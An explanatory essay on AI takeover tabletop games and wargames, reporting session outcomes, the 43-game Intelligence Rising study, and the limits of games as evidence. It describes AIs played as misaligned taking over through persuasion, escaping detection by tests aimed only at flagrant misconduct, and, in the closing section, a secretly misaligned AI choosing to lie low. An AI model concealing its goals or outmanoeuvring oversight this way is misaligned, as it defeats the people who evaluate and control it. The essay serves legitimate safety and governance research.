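The AI Futures Project has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times, with participants including AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when a US company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The organisers chose this moment because they consider it the last point where their forecast is anywhere near robust. After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

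Intelligence Rising starts earlier in the technology's development and covers more years. The three games differ most in which side the participants play.

| | The Treacherous Turn | AI Futures exercise | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays the AI | All the players together | A participant | Nobody; AI is a technology that teams develop |
| How its goals are set | By the scenario | By chance, from aligned, misaligned and mixed goals | Dice usually decide whether the most advanced AI is safe |
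| Who plays the humans | The GM | The other participants | Teams playing states and companies |
| Length | Three to four hours per playtest session | Four hours, for 8–14 people | Four to five hours |
| Who rules on outcomes | The GM, with dice | The GM | A facilitator, with dice |

The times are approximate. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) mentions a shorter version of Intelligence Rising, and a participant in an AI Futures game recalled it taking more than six hours.

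The Treacherous Turn suits the search for attacks, but one GM has to make up what the president, the engineers and the police all do. In the AI Futures exercise, most of the participants work on the human response. The project considers this an advantage over writing alone, because the story is less likely to depend on somebody overlooking an obvious move when each person pursues the interests of one role. A reader objected that real leaders sometimes act from ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be too tidy.

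Adler, who played the AI in one exercise, began by rolling dice to determine its goals. If the other participants don't know those goals, they have to decide how far to trust an AI that behaves well, which is the problem Bostrom described. Players of The Treacherous Turn don't face this problem because they play the AI.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has described two AI Futures sessions with opposite results. The first used a scenario similar to "Plan A", in which an unusually competent US administration that is worried about AI leads an international agreement to pause development. The humans won easily. In the second, China had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. China had much less computing power and little to offer a United States that was ahead and didn't care about the risk of a takeover. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly, though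 it had little time because the session began only about nine months before superintelligence.

Two sessions are too few to separate the effect of the scenario from that of the players. The humans' victory also depended heavily on an assumption made before play began. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that his team's written version of Plan A is deliberately a bit optimistic because it assumes the government does what they recommend. Kwa's sessions suggest this assumption matters a great deal but can't show how likely it is to hold.

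In another AI Futures exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, but they refused to build much more intelligent successors because they doubted they could control them. Kokotajlo had imagined this problem for the players in his 2021 proposal, though here it arose in an exercise where most participants played humans.

### What 43 games of Intelligence Rising found

Intelligence Rising is older than The Treacherous Turn. Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge and two colleagues at Oxford explored a first, unstructured version in July 2017. A commenter on Kokotajlo's 2021 proposal, *Two AI risk related game design ideas*, recommended learning from Avin's game. The *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes five later versions, including one for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

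In the version that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among technologies on a branching chart that ends in systems such as AGI. Teams commit to their actions without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some actions secret. The facilitator then works out the results of all the actions together.

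Three facilitators reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Each listed lessons separately, and a fourth researcher helped them sort the lists into themes. They reported that races were destabilising. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to keep it from deploying the most advanced AI. Agreements to slow down were rare, and when the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, at least one usually chose to cheat.

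The most striking result is that no team ever accepted an offer to delay deploying its AI because of safety concerns. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly made this offer to the team with the most advanced AI. Many players knew about AI safety and had spent the game telling others how important it was. This is worrying, but the players' situation differed from a chief executive's. They had spent four hours trying to win, the session was about to end, and a bad dice roll would not kill anyone in real life.

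The facilitators also observed that companies usually outpaced governments, but this partly reflects the rules, which they had designed to produce that result unless governments acted early. They found that China tended to behave more responsibly and predictably than the United States. However, the players came mostly from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones, so this finding may reflect how Western players imagine China more than how China would behave.

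The study has other limits, most of which the facilitators acknowledge. All three helped design the game and write the study, and they regularly exchanged experiences, so their impressions are not independent. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. This probably made play better informed, but it also means the results come largely from a community with shared expectations.

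The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts, to surprise the players. They later found, "to our chagrin", that the game's pace was closer to what happened than their forecasts were.

### Objections to games as evidence

The most obvious difficulty is that people can't play something smarter than themselves. When Adler played the AI, he noticed that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans than his. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes another crisis game, in which the players largely agreed at the end that a rogue superintelligence would outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps by "something we'd never even think of". They may have been right, but they could have reached that conclusion without playing. A commenter on Kokotajlo's proposal argued that even if a designer could simulate an adversary smarter than the players, the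 game wouldn't be fun, because losing isn't fun.

The Treacherous Turn avoids the second problem by putting the players on the AI's side. It also reduces the first, because several players can spend ten minutes discussing a conversation that lasts ten seconds in the story, while the GM has to respond alone. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* proposed going further and letting an online crowd play the AI against a small group of humans. Both arrangements give the AI an advantage over its opponents, though neither produces superintelligence.

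A game is better at showing that a plan is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. If ordinary players get past a safety measure in a way that would also work outside the game, a smarter AI could presumably do the same, but the players' failure is only weak evidence that the measure would hold.

That condition is hard to meet because stories tend to become dramatic. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix that about 40 people tested in Berkeley. Three of them played "the public". They spent two rounds grumbling and feeling anxious, then decided to attempt some sort of coup against the US government. A frightened public might do that, but the players might also have done it because they had travelled to a game and had nothing else to do in it. The AI Futures Project reports that its exercises always include cyberattacks, which may likewise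 reflect the game setting rather than what would really happen.

A related problem is that a player acting as an AI will easily fall back on human motives such as ambition, resentment or fear of death. Drawing the AI's goals at random helps, because the player then has to work from goals somebody else wrote. The smile-counting score in The Treacherous Turn's starter scenario helps in the same way. The player still has to interpret the goal, and may make the AI braver or more impatient than the goal requires.

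The GM's rulings also matter. The person who had played both the six-hour AI Futures game and The Endgame wished they could respond accurately to creative strategies, but the results seemed to depend on whatever the GM could decide quickly. In The Endgame, players had no fixed resources and couldn't tell in advance what the GM would allow. Kokotajlo expected a similar problem in 2021, when he warned that his proposed game would probably be very difficult to run at first because its world would be so unfamiliar. If a GM lets the AI talk a president into anything, persuasion will look like the greatest danger. From his second session, Kwa concluded that AIs could take over through persuasion early in a game, but he wasn't sure real AIs would be as persuasive as they were at the table.

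Firmer rules can reduce this dependence. The Treacherous Turn's compute budget, for example, prevents the AGI from doing everything at once, whatever the GM thinks of its plans. Organisers can also repeat a scenario with different people, as the research organisation RAND did for *Infinite Potential*. RAND ran its scenario four times, with participants advising the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, so readers can at least ask whether a problem came up with more than one group.

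An AI could also do some of the GM's work. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in a CIA journal, describes software that uses language models to play characters in open-ended wargames, introduce new events and evaluate the results. A model can rule on many more games than a person can, so organisers could run the same plan a hundred times. But if the model consistently overrates some kind of attack, every run will repeat the mistake.

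The better reply to all these objections is that a game can be useful without predicting anything. In RAND's exercise, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government therefore needs a way to find out who is responsible before it chooses a response, and officials can check whether they have such a way without deciding how likely an attack is. Similarly, the US laboratories in Kwa's second session missed the AI's misalignment because they tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Kwa pointed out that the real world also lacks good tests for power-seeking and persuasion.

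Some governments now use tabletop exercises for this kind of preparation. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. These sessions are much closer to Kokotajlo's hope of preparing decision-makers than anything The Treacherous Turn is known to have done.

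### Today's date and the newest AI

In his 2023 announcement, Kokotajlo joked that source material for takeover scenarios was getting easier to find every month. He wrote that a GM would soon only have to give today's date, tell the players that they were the newest AI system and secretly misaligned, and ask what they did next.

In the nursing-home scenario that *AI takeover tabletop RPG* advertised in 2022, the AI still had to find a way onto the internet. By 2026, people were routinely giving AI agents web access so the agents could work for them.

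A GM who tried Kokotajlo's opening in December 2026 could take much of the setting from the news. For many systems, the GM could also skip the search for an internet connection. The players' first decision would be harder than the nursing-home AI's. If they accepted the reasoning in *AI 2027*, they might decide to stay where they were and keep doing good work.
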